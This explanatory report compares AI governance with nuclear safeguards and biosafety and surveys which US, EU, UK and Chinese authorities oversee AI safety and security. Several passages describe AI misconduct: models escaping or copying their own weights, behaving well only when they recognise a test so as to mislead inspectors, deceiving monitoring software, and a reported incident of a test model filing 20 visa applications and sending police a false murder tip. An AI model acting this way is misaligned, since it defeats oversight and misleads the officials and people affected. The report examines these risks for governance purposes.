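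As Hatz summarises it, Ding argues that how easily two sides can share safety and security techniques depends more on the complexity of the technology and their trust in each other than on which field the techniques come from. One might otherwise expect safety techniques to be easy to share and security techniques to be hard, because the two professions treat information so differently. Complex techniques from either field require close technical cooperation, in which each side risks exposing sensitive information.

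Permissive action links are coded locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. One government can recommend them to another without revealing much sensitive information. But to help fit an advanced lock inside a warhead, engineers might have to discuss how the warhead works, and the government giving the help might reveal how to defeat its own locks.

AI techniques probably vary in the same way. A company can explain in a sentence that training should pause if nobody answers an alert. Helping a competitor monitor its model's internal workings could require seeing the competitor's weights or revealing how the helper trained its own model. Ding's study suggests that proposals for "permissive action links for AI" will run into this problem. But the study covers only a few cases over several decades, so it is hard to separate the effect of complexity from the effect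 of political changes such as the end of the Cold War.

Trust between the United States and China is scarce at the moment. Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that when the two countries began to cooperate, China was a latecomer eager to learn and the United States was ahead in every nuclear field. In AI, by contrast, both countries have leading companies with secrets to protect. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), a nonprofit, reports that strategic competition has derailed official talks even on nuclear security. It helped to hold a meeting of experts near Beijing in July instead.

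Sharing could also backfire. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which safety work can increase total risk because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. If a technique halved the danger from each AI system but led a country to run three times as many, total danger would rise by half.

### Proposals that borrow from the nuclear system

Hatz groups the 43 works by the problem they address, but many of their proposals also correspond to one of the three nuclear tasks.

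| Nuclear task | AI counterpart | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Standards, incident reports and liability for accidents | A national regulator |
| Security | Protection of model weights and chips against theft | The company and its government |
| Safeguards | Verification that states and companies keep to agreed limits | Foreign or international inspectors |

On safety, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues want developers to show that certain risks are below preset limits, as nuclear regulation requires. Ortega recommends that developers decide beforehand which incidents they must report. Trout draws on nuclear liability law, which often makes a plant's operator pay for an accident up to a limit, backed by insurance or government money. Hatz finds this group of works quite optimistic. The optimism is partly justified, because a country can adopt such rules without waiting for its rivals.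 But a regulator that demands proof of low risk needs a way to measure it, and nobody has one for catastrophic AI risks.

On security, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) propose keeping AI model weights and advanced chips away from terrorists and other rogue actors, much as governments do with weapons material. They combine this with a form of deterrence called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which a state that tried to dominate others through superintelligent AI would expect its rivals to attack the computers it was using.

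Soviet spies obtained information from the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, despite its tight security. In his history of the atomic bomb, Toby Ord concludes that an AI project can't count on a long lead in which to finish its safety work, because its key ideas would leak. Leaks are less of a worry for model weights, because a spy can memorise an idea but not a file of several hundred gigabytes.

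The safeguards proposals start from a bargain in which states accept inspection in exchange for access. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), named after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", proposes that member states regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI widely, and together restrict supplies of chips and other essential inputs to non-members. Emery-Xu and colleagues would adapt the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to allow a limited spread of advanced AI, with rules for its use. Both proposals could reproduce the inequality that states without nuclear weapons complain about.

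The idea is still attracting supporters in 2026. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, argue that the world has governed risks ranging from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI. Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Üzümcü used to head the international chemical weapons inspectorate.

*AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which states delay superintelligence until 2040, with separate plans for verification and for security. The scenario departs from nuclear practice by making all AI research public, which would let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Each side would also be able to destroy the other's computing power. Publishing the research would leave many fewer secrets to guard, but it would make the agreement depend more on control of the computers, because anyone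 with enough of them could use the published methods.

### What could inspectors count?

The accounting used to detect missing plutonium does not work for software. Suppose a data centre starts the year with one copy of a model and neither receives nor ships any. It should end the year with one copy. If a thief copies the weights, the data centre still has its copy, so the accounts balance despite the theft.

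Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an IAEA for AI is unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control. Other critics point out that AI develops faster than institutions can respond, that the world has had no shared shock like the bombing of Hiroshima, and that states disagree about how dangerous AI is.

The usual proposal for adapting nuclear safeguards to AI is to count chips. Sastry and colleagues (2024) argue that governments can control chips more easily than data or algorithms because chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. But they also acknowledge that chips, which aren't radioactive, are harder to detect than uranium, and that the release of a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel. Someone who obtains the model's weights avoids the cost of training and needs far fewer chips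 to run the model than to train it.

A limit on chips would also become looser as training methods improved. If developers needed half as much computing each year to train the same model, then three years from now 10,000 chips could do what takes 80,000 today. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall this quickly, but an agreement on chips would need regular revision to stay as strict.

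AI safeguards would also have to account for private companies. Governments led the early development of nuclear technology, and the IAEA makes its safeguards agreements with states. An AI company could hide a training run from its government, or the two could hide it together from everyone else. A government would therefore have to inspect its companies, and foreign inspectors would have to check the government.

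Mauricio Baker (2023) thinks verification could still become about as manageable for AI as it has been for nuclear weapons, if states concentrate on hardware and develop the methods and institutions early. This is a reasonable standard, because nuclear inspectors can't be certain either, as the 3 kg weighing error shows. Hickey (2024) draws on the treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles to argue that states should make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart, so that inspectors have something definite to look for.

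### A material that can act

Nuclear safety covers accidents such as plutonium leaks, security covers theft, and safeguards cover diversion by governments. A misaligned AI does not clearly fit any one of these categories because, unlike plutonium, it might try to escape. It could malfunction, or copy its own weights as a dishonest employee might. It could also mislead inspectors by behaving well whenever it recognised a test, without its government knowing.

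Companies can deal with much of this by applying security measures to the model itself. Nuclear plant operators share details of their security arrangements only with staff who need to know them, and an AI company could likewise keep its monitoring plans out of the files its models can read.

International inspectors have another reason to prefer counting chips, which is that the number of chips in a building and the electricity they use do not depend on how a model behaves in a test. This advantage disappears if the inspectors rely on records that the model helps keep, so they would need meters and cameras outside its control. Even then, they would learn how much computing a company had used, but not whether the resulting model was safe.

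### Is the comparison still useful?

Hatz accepts most of these differences but argues that critics misunderstand the purpose of the comparison. In Hatz's view, researchers can use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn what will not work, and discuss ambitious proposals more easily, even if AI does not closely resemble uranium.

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activities. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. By this reasoning, a country that leads in AI should not expect its rivals to accept limits that preserve its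 lead.

Hatz's defence is a little too easy, though, because almost any comparison would succeed if finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI counts as a success. The review also left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so it can't show how often researchers looked at nuclear history and found nothing to use.

The case for studying ambitious plans early is stronger. Zaidi and Dafoe found that between 1944 and 1951, leaders seriously considered proposals for international control that would normally have seemed naive. Similarly, after Chernobyl, states that had left safety law to national governments for 30 years agreed on two conventions within months. If an AI accident creates such an opportunity, negotiators will have little time to work out how to count chips or whom to let into a data centre.

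## What can AI governance learn from biosafety and biosecurity?

A thief can steal a trace of anthrax bacteria and grow more, so the laboratory's stock can look complete after the theft. Copying an AI model likewise leaves the original in place. Biologists have long had to protect something that multiplies, and AI companies have borrowed some of their methods. In 2023 Anthropic modelled its safety levels on the biosafety levels US laboratories use for dangerous germs. It has since dropped much of that scheme, partly because it found fixed lists of precautions too rigid for models that did not exist yet.

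WHO's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) distinguishes biosafety, which prevents unintended exposure to biological agents and their accidental release, from biosecurity, which prevents their loss, theft, misuse or deliberate release. If a technician pricks a finger on a contaminated needle, that is a biosafety failure, but if the technician takes a culture home to poison a neighbour, that is a biosecurity failure. The distinction mostly depends on intent, but loss is an exception, because a courier who accidentally leaves a parcel of plague bacteria on a train has caused a biosecurity problem.

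Biosafety and biosecurity can conflict. A sign on a lab door that names the germs inside warns cleaners and firefighters, but it also shows a thief where to look.

### Four levels of containment

US laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels (BSLs), each of which adds to the precautions of the one below.

| Level | Typical germ | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | A sink, a door and good habits; staff work on an open bench |
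| BSL-2 | *Salmonella*, which makes people ill but is usually treatable | Trained staff, restricted access, ventilated cabinets for work that could splash or spray |
| BSL-3 | Tuberculosis bacteria, which can kill people who inhale them | Two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inwards, cabinets for all open work |
| BSL-4 | Ebola virus, which is often fatal | An isolated zone, filtered exhaust air, sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply |

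A laboratory chooses a biosafety level (BSL) by considering how the germ spreads, how ill it makes people, whether doctors can treat it and what the staff plan to do with it. The same germ can therefore need different levels for different work. During the covid pandemic, US laboratories could test patients' swabs at BSL-2 but needed BSL-3 to grow the virus.

These precautions mainly guard against accidents. Inward airflow keeps bacteria from drifting into the corridor, but it won't stop an employee from stealing a tube of them.

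### The anthrax letters

Before 2001, US rules on dangerous germs dealt mostly with shipping. A laboratory had to register to send or receive certain agents, but not to keep them.

In autumn 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at an Army laboratory in Maryland. Ivins died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors brought charges, so no court tested the case. In 2011 a National Research Council panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

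If the FBI was right that Ivins was the attacker, he was an insider with a pass, the necessary skill and a legitimate reason to handle anthrax, so better airflow would not have stopped him. Congress passed laws in 2001 and 2002 that required laboratories to register the dangerous agents they held and the government to vet everyone with access. Biosecurity became a separate activity with its own list of agents and inspections. But vetting might not have caught Ivins, who had worked at the laboratory for two decades.

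By 2006, laboratories had separate biosafety and biosecurity rules for the same stored materials. That year, WHO proposed handling the two together as "biorisk management". The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Biorisk Management* describes the aim as a balance between long-established biosafety procedures and newer, broader ideas about biosecurity. In 2019, ISO 35001 made this approach an international standard for laboratories. Under the standard, managers identify safety and security risks, put named people in charge of the controls, check that the controls work and correct them when they don't.

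Biosafety and biosecurity can be managed together without being assessed in a single analysis. According to EU CBRN CoE's *WHO Laboratory Biosecurity Guidance 2024* (2026), the WHO guidance still focuses on a specific biosecurity risk assessment. It also recommends a stronger role for each institution's biosafety committee in reviewing research and proposes two tiers of national oversight. MLO's *WHO updates laboratory biosecurity guidance* adds that the guidance now covers risks from artificial intelligence and the protection of laboratories during wars and natural disasters.

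### Making a virus more dangerous

Some experiments raise both biosafety and biosecurity concerns. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam worked on H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread from person to person. They introduced mutations and passed the virus from ferret to ferret until it could spread through the air. Research that gives a germ new abilities is called gain-of-function research.

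The biosafety worry was that a staff member might catch the new virus and infect others, while the biosecurity worry was that somebody might use the published mutations to make it. Supporters replied that health officials could watch for the same mutations in wild birds. A US advisory board first asked journals to leave out the details, but changed its mind after the papers were revised. Both Fouchier's paper and a similar one appeared in 2012.

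In 2014, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the accident risk. US records showed four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory per year. They put the chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic at between 5% and 60%, which makes the risk of a pandemic roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory per year. Ten laboratories working for ten years would therefore have about a 1% to 10% chance of causing one. Fouchier, accounting for his own laboratory's precautions, calculated that an escape would happen about once every 33 billion years. The estimates differ enormously, even though people can visit and inspect the laboratory. Neither calculation covers biosecurity, because records of accidental infections can't be used to estimate how likely somebody is to misuse a published recipe.

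### US policy in 2025 and 2026

The US government paused funding for some of these experiments in 2014 and resumed it in 2017 with case-by-case review. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to pause "dangerous" gain-of-function research again and write a stricter policy, which the White House published in July 2026.

The new policy appears to cover all pathogens, whereas earlier rules concentrated on those that could cause a pandemic, according to the Chinese science magazine *Keji Daobao* (2026). It bans federal funding for seven kinds of research, including work that makes a germ spread more easily or evade the immune system. Researchers must check their own work for possible serious harm before they apply for funding, and an independent board, instead of the funding agency, will review doubtful cases. Those who break the rules may lose their funding and be barred from new federal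 life-science grants for five years. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* also covers the restrictions on work abroad. The policy does not apply to privately funded research, and Congress would have to pass a law to include it.

Lipsitch has long wanted tighter rules but thinks this policy could be both too lax and too strict because its wording is so uncertain. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, expects it to scare people away from infectious disease research in general. Forty projects that the government stopped in 2025 remain on hold, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Experts quoted in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) warn that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

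A law that restricted any AI model capable of "serious harm" would have the same problem, since developers couldn't tell beforehand which models it covered. The independent board is a better precedent. Under the old system, the agency that wanted the research also judged its risks, and AI companies are in roughly the same position today.

A second reform would change which research the rules cover. The current guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder, grew out of worries about genetic engineering in the 1970s and apply to work with engineered genetic material. A laboratory growing a deadly natural virus could therefore fall outside them. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to extend oversight to all biohazards and to cut paperwork for low-risk work. Some AI laws resemble the current NIH guidelines because they cover models based on how much computing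 was used to train them instead of what the models can do.

### From biosafety levels to AI Safety Levels

Anthropic (2023) based its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) "loosely" on the biosafety levels. It separated containment risks, which come from merely possessing a model, from deployment risks, which come from people using the model.

| Level | What the model can do | Containment | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
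| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of danger, such as giving weapons information too unreliable to use | Protect the weights from opportunistic thieves | Usage rules, trained refusals, a way to report harmful answers |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive unaided | Keep out non-state thieves and make theft expensive for states | Automatic detection of misuse, time limits for dealing with jailbreaks, expert red teaming |
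| ASL-4 and above | To be defined later | To be defined later | To be defined later |

Containment here combines biosecurity and biosafety, since it covers both theft of the weights and a model's escape during internal use. Deployment has no real equivalent in the biosafety levels, because a BSL-4 laboratory doesn't give the public access to its viruses. The closest comparison is a culture collection, which sends samples to laboratories it has checked.

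Anthropic now does something similar. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. As with the covid virus, the precautions depend on the work being done as well as on the model itself.

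Both schemes also allow a level to be lowered. A vaccine can make a germ less dangerous to handle, and under the 2023 policy better defences against biological attack could move a model from ASL-3 to ASL-2. The one exception was that Anthropic would not lower a model's level because a rival had an equally dangerous model, since each company could then use the others as an excuse.

### What is left of the levels

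Anthropic has revised the policy repeatedly, and its current text, version 3.4, keeps little of the original ladder. The changelog records how this happened:

- **October 2024.** "ASL" now referred only to sets of safeguards and no longer to models. An early ability to copy itself stopped being enough to put a model under ASL-3.
- **March 2025.** Anthropic gave up its promise to define the tests for each level before reaching the one below, because dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".
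- **May 2025.** It excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Eight days later it applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4, which it could not show to be below the threshold.
- **February 2026.** A complete rewrite stopped using levels to set requirements for future models.

Anthropic still uses the name "ASL-3" for protections already in place. For more capable models, its policy describes the argument a developer should be able to make and leaves the choice of controls open. GovAI prefers an honest policy to promises that a company won't keep, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

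Biologists had already moved in this direction. In 2020 the WHO's biosafety manual replaced the four levels with precautions that each laboratory chooses through its own risk assessment, although US laboratories kept the levels. Flexible rules make sense when a fixed list would demand too much for one experiment and too little for another, but they depend more on the judgement of whoever assesses the risk. At a laboratory, a committee and often a government inspector can challenge that person's judgement. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on a risk report, and outside review is compulsory only in certain cases.

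Excluding insiders looks odd after the anthrax letters. Anthropic reasoned that a weapons catastrophe would probably require many people to have an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause this than theft by one of a few employees. The comparison with Ivins partly supports this reasoning, because someone who steals anthrax has most of a weapon, while someone who steals a model still has to build one. But unlike a jailbreak, which the company can repair, a theft can't be undone once the thief has put the weights online.

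The policy addresses insiders again at its highest threshold, which covers AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. At that threshold, a developer should be able to show that even malicious staff with the greatest access, up to the chief executive, could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. The policy recommends this for the whole industry but does not promise it.

### Setting a level for something new

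A laboratory that receives a sample of Ebola can consult records from decades of outbreaks before handling it. An AI developer has no such record for a new model and learns what it can do by testing it during and after training. The 2023 policy acknowledged this difference and compared the work to "building the airplane while flying it".

Gain-of-function research is a closer match for AI development than storing known germs is. Fouchier could not look up how the new virus would spread, because it did not exist yet. Biologists therefore choose the containment before the experiment, based on the worst result they think plausible. They already have to think this way about "mirror life", hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of natural molecules, which in theory could threaten all living things. Nobody has made one, but the July 2026 policy bans federal funding for the work.

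Anthropic also tried to plan ahead. Its early policy called for a safety margin, so that a model that passed its tests would still be below the danger threshold after a sixfold increase in effective computing, which combines computing power with better training methods. A year later, the company found that it could not confidently predict such a margin with its techniques (Anthropic, 2026). Without a reliable forecast, a developer has to apply strict security early, as Anthropic did with Opus 4, or risk applying it late.

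Unlike a virus in a freezer, a model can also become more capable after its tests, when somebody gives it better tools or a little more training. The 2023 policy therefore counted any ability that could be brought out by extra work costing less than 1% of the training bill. For a model that cost $100 million to train, testers had to consider what another $1 million could achieve.

A virus can evolve resistance to a drug, but it doesn't plan, and it won't behave harmlessly because it recognises a safety test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Laboratory doors and airflow are designed to contain germs, which don't look for a way out, so containing a model also requires the measures that companies use against untrustworthy staff.

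It is hard to tell when a threshold has been crossed, as a case from autumn 2026 shows. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to AI doing the research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had crossed this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and that most of the researchers involved leaned towards "not crossed".

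On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall progress and the models it expected to build. It did not think its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, but it was unsure. A laboratory can identify the freezer that holds a dangerous virus, but the danger here came from a trend in AI progress. Anthropic also admitted that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

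On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In the terms of the 2023 policy, the pause reduces deployment risks but does less about containment risks, because a thief could still steal an unreleased model, and the model could still misbehave inside the company. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay in which Anthropic's chief executive announced the pause, calls for legal speed limits on AI that improves itself but describes stopping or pausing development altogether as "both infeasible and undesirable". The 2014 pause on gain-of-function research came at an earlier stage, withholding funding for experiments before anyone had made the virus.

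## Which authorities are responsible for AI safety and which for AI security?

Governments divide most of the responsibility for AI safety and security by product. For example, the agency that approves medical devices also approves those that contain AI, and it usually checks them for protection against both accidents and attacks. Responsibility for a general-purpose model that isn't part of any regulated product is much less clear. The table lists the main bodies in late 2026.

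| | An insulin pump that uses AI | Computer security in general | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Independent assessors and national regulators | National response teams and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | The European Commission's AI Office |
| United States | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), mostly through advice | A voluntary testing centre, some states and a White House task force |
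| United Kingdom | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | National Cyber Security Centre | AI Security Institute, through research and voluntary tests |
| China | National Medical Products Administration | Cyberspace Administration and the police | Cyberspace Administration |

### The European Union's rules and dates

Article 15 of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, sets both safety and security requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or controls a medical device. These systems must cope with errors and faults, and withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to change how they behave.

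Suppose an insulin pump reads a glucose sensor and uses AI to set the dose every few minutes. The rule on faults covers a sensor that slips out of place, and the rule on third parties covers a stranger who transmits false readings. If the AI learned to mislead the pump's monitoring software, only the rule on faults would clearly apply, because the AI is not a third party.

Article 15 does not yet bind the pump's maker. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

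| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55, on the most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting of flaws that attackers are exploiting | 11 September 2026 |
| AI Act, new bans on AI that makes sexual images of children or of people who have not consented | 2 December 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 15, for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
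| Cyber Resilience Act, most other duties | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 15, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The delay affects only the chapter on high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Act's rules for the largest general-purpose models are therefore already binding, while its high-risk rules won't apply to the pump's AI until 2028. Medical device law covers the pump in the meantime.

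The amendment also narrows the term "safety component", which helps determine which systems are high-risk. AI that only assists users or improves performance does not automatically count if its failure would not endanger anyone. The Act already excluded components of critical infrastructure that serve only cybersecurity. An AI system used only to detect intruders on a waterworks' network is therefore not a safety component, even though an undetected intruder might poison the water.

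The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, from baby monitors to operating systems. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours. A high-risk AI product that meets the Act's security requirements generally also satisfies the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. Medical devices and cars are exempt because they have their own security rules.

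Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to test them, including with simulated attacks, and to reduce risks to society at large. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the computers it runs on. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Its Safety and Security chapter has separate commitments for safety and security. Safety measures limit the harm a model can do and must withstand jailbreaks, while security measures protect the model from theft. The code therefore separates the two mostly by whether the harm comes from the model or is done to it. If it separated them by intent, jailbreaks would fall under security.

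The code gives a developer two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. The five-day deadline applies whether someone steals the model's weights or the model copies them out itself, so the developer doesn't have to decide before reporting whether to treat the model as faulty or as an adversary.

The new bans on sexual images also combine ideas from safety and security. They cover AI intended to make such images, as well as AI whose provider lacks adequate safeguards and for which such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. When authorities judge the safeguards, they consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", a term from safety engineering. Under the law, such misuse explicitly includes attempts to get round the safeguards.

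### One insulin pump, two kinds of review

An American company that wants to sell the same pump applies to the FDA. For the traditional safety part of the review, the company lists hazards such as an overdose, estimates how likely and severe each one is, and shows how the design reduces the risk.

In December 2022, Congress added cybersecurity to the FDA's review of medical devices. For devices that contain software and can connect to the internet, the application must include a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, evidence that the device is reasonably secure, and a list of its software components. The FDA can refuse to review an application without them.

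In its guidance, the FDA asks companies to estimate safety and security risks differently. A company can use records of how often a sensor slips to estimate that risk, but for the risk that a stranger transmits false readings, it should assess how easily someone could do it.

In 2019 the FDA warned that someone near a patient could connect wirelessly to certain Medtronic insulin pumps and change their settings. Medtronic recalled the pumps, although the FDA knew of no patient who had been harmed this way.

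Having one agency do both reviews also helps with updates. The 2022 law lets a company get specified future changes approved in advance, such as retraining the pump's AI on new data within set limits. The FDA generally allows routine security patches without a new review, so a company can fix a flaw quickly, though the FDA has to trust the company to recognise a patch that affects the dose.

### Recalls for cars, warnings for everything else

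In 2015 two security researchers took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while a journalist was driving it on a motorway. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety, treated the vulnerability as a safety defect, like a faulty brake.

CISA covers a broader subject but has weaker powers. In 2022 it warned that attackers could exploit flaws in a Chinese-made GPS tracker to cut off a vehicle's fuel. The manufacturer had not fixed them, and CISA could only advise owners on how to protect themselves. It can give binding orders to civilian federal agencies, but mostly not to private companies.

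Both agencies can therefore be involved with the same car. This overlap does little harm if they share information, because CISA can spot a flaw that affects many products and the road-safety agency can order a recall.

### Who tests American frontier models?

The US standards agency, NIST, runs a small group, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that developers voluntarily let CAISI test models before release, and that the tests focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May.

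An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave other agencies the lead. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), it directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to design a classified test for identifying the most important models. NIST has only a consulting role. The test measures advanced hacking ability, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, so it would not identify a model that is merely unreliable. Developers of the models it identifies may choose to give the government access for up to 30 days (Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026)).

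The voluntary approach lasted ten days. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic suspended both for everyone, as The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reports. The administration had promised in its earlier June order not to force companies to comply, as Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) notes. In August officials told companies that the government would not publish its framework for voluntary reviews. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that some firms might not take part because they knew too little about it.

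California has the most specific rules. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish a safety framework, follow it and report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These incidents include the theft of a model's weights and a loss of control over a model, if either leads to death or injury. The state can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation.

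Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, if this happens outside a test and significantly raises the risk of catastrophe. Singhal objects that this definition leaves out whoever prompted or configured the model. Congress may override parts of the state's approach. Pillsbury, another law firm, describes a bipartisan draft bill that would temporarily suspend certain state AI laws.

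On 4 October President Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, and it reports to the president and the White House chief of staff (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold reports in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (2026) that the task force is concentrating on using existing law.

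### What changed in the British institute's name?

In February 2025 the United Kingdom renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute kept its work on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. It added a team, run jointly with the interior ministry, to study the use of AI for crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It stopped working on bias and freedom of speech.

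The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) criticised the new remit for covering only harms with a clear perpetrator. An AI that runs a water system or an electricity grid could fail badly without any perpetrator. The critique compares this focus to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane but not whether the aeroplane works. Other observers expected less to change. In Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, Chris Sestito, who runs an AI security company, says earlier policy had been largely ineffective anyway.

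The institute's later work included research on risks that can arise without criminals, which suggests that the critics took the announcement too literally. In April 2025 it published tests of whether models could copy themselves and keep running without human help. In July it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. It also took part in a study of how well chatbots change people's political opinions, with nearly 77,000 participants.

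The topics the institute dropped still matter. If a hiring model rejects qualified women, for example, the institute will probably leave the problem to the equality regulator. The institute also had no legal power to make companies hand over a model or to stop a release when it began, and it gained none when it was renamed.

### One framework in China

China's AI Safety Governance Framework comes from the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, and its Chinese title uses *anquan*, which means both safety and security. The first edition, from 2024, groups unreliable answers with theft of a model's parameters and deliberate attacks on its inputs as risks of models and algorithms. The 2025 edition goes further on loss of control than most Western documents. Singhal notes that it warns future systems may compete with humanity for control.

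The framework is guidance, but the Cyberspace Administration, the main internet regulator, also has binding rules. Since 2023, companies have needed a security assessment before they offer the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Much of the assessment concerns political content, so *anquan* also covers the chatbot's output about the government.

A single framework makes it less likely that two offices will each leave a problem to the other. A developer whose model invents medical advice and leaks its users' data can look up both problems in one document. But the document doesn't specify which problem to test against random errors and which against a determined attacker. A company could pass a political content test and still know little about either problem.

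### Twenty visa applications

In October 2026 Anthropic told the US State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. An Anthropic model also sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a murder. An official quoted in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) said that nobody had processed the applications and that the model had not hacked the department's systems.

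Judging by the public account, the incident involved no attacker and no regulated product. It is hard to find an American authority whose ordinary work covers such a case.

| Authority | Why the visa case fits badly |
|---|---|
| FDA and the road-safety agency | It involved no medical device or vehicle |
| CISA | Nobody broke into anything |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Nobody was hurt, and the model deceived a government department instead of its developer |
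| Prosecutors | Fraud laws generally require a person who meant to deceive |

The Super Intelligence Force told all AI companies to report incidents involving their models immediately and repair the damage, calling this "not optional". It named no penalty for failing to report and did not say which law creates the duty. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Pentagon official will build the reporting system, which is meant to give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues. The last category would presumably include cases where a model fills in forms without being asked.

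*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Scott Kupor, one of the task force's leaders, said the work might be divided among several agencies (Curi, 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*). That would suit the pump and car cases, but no agency would be responsible for the visa case unless one also took on whatever the others didn't cover.

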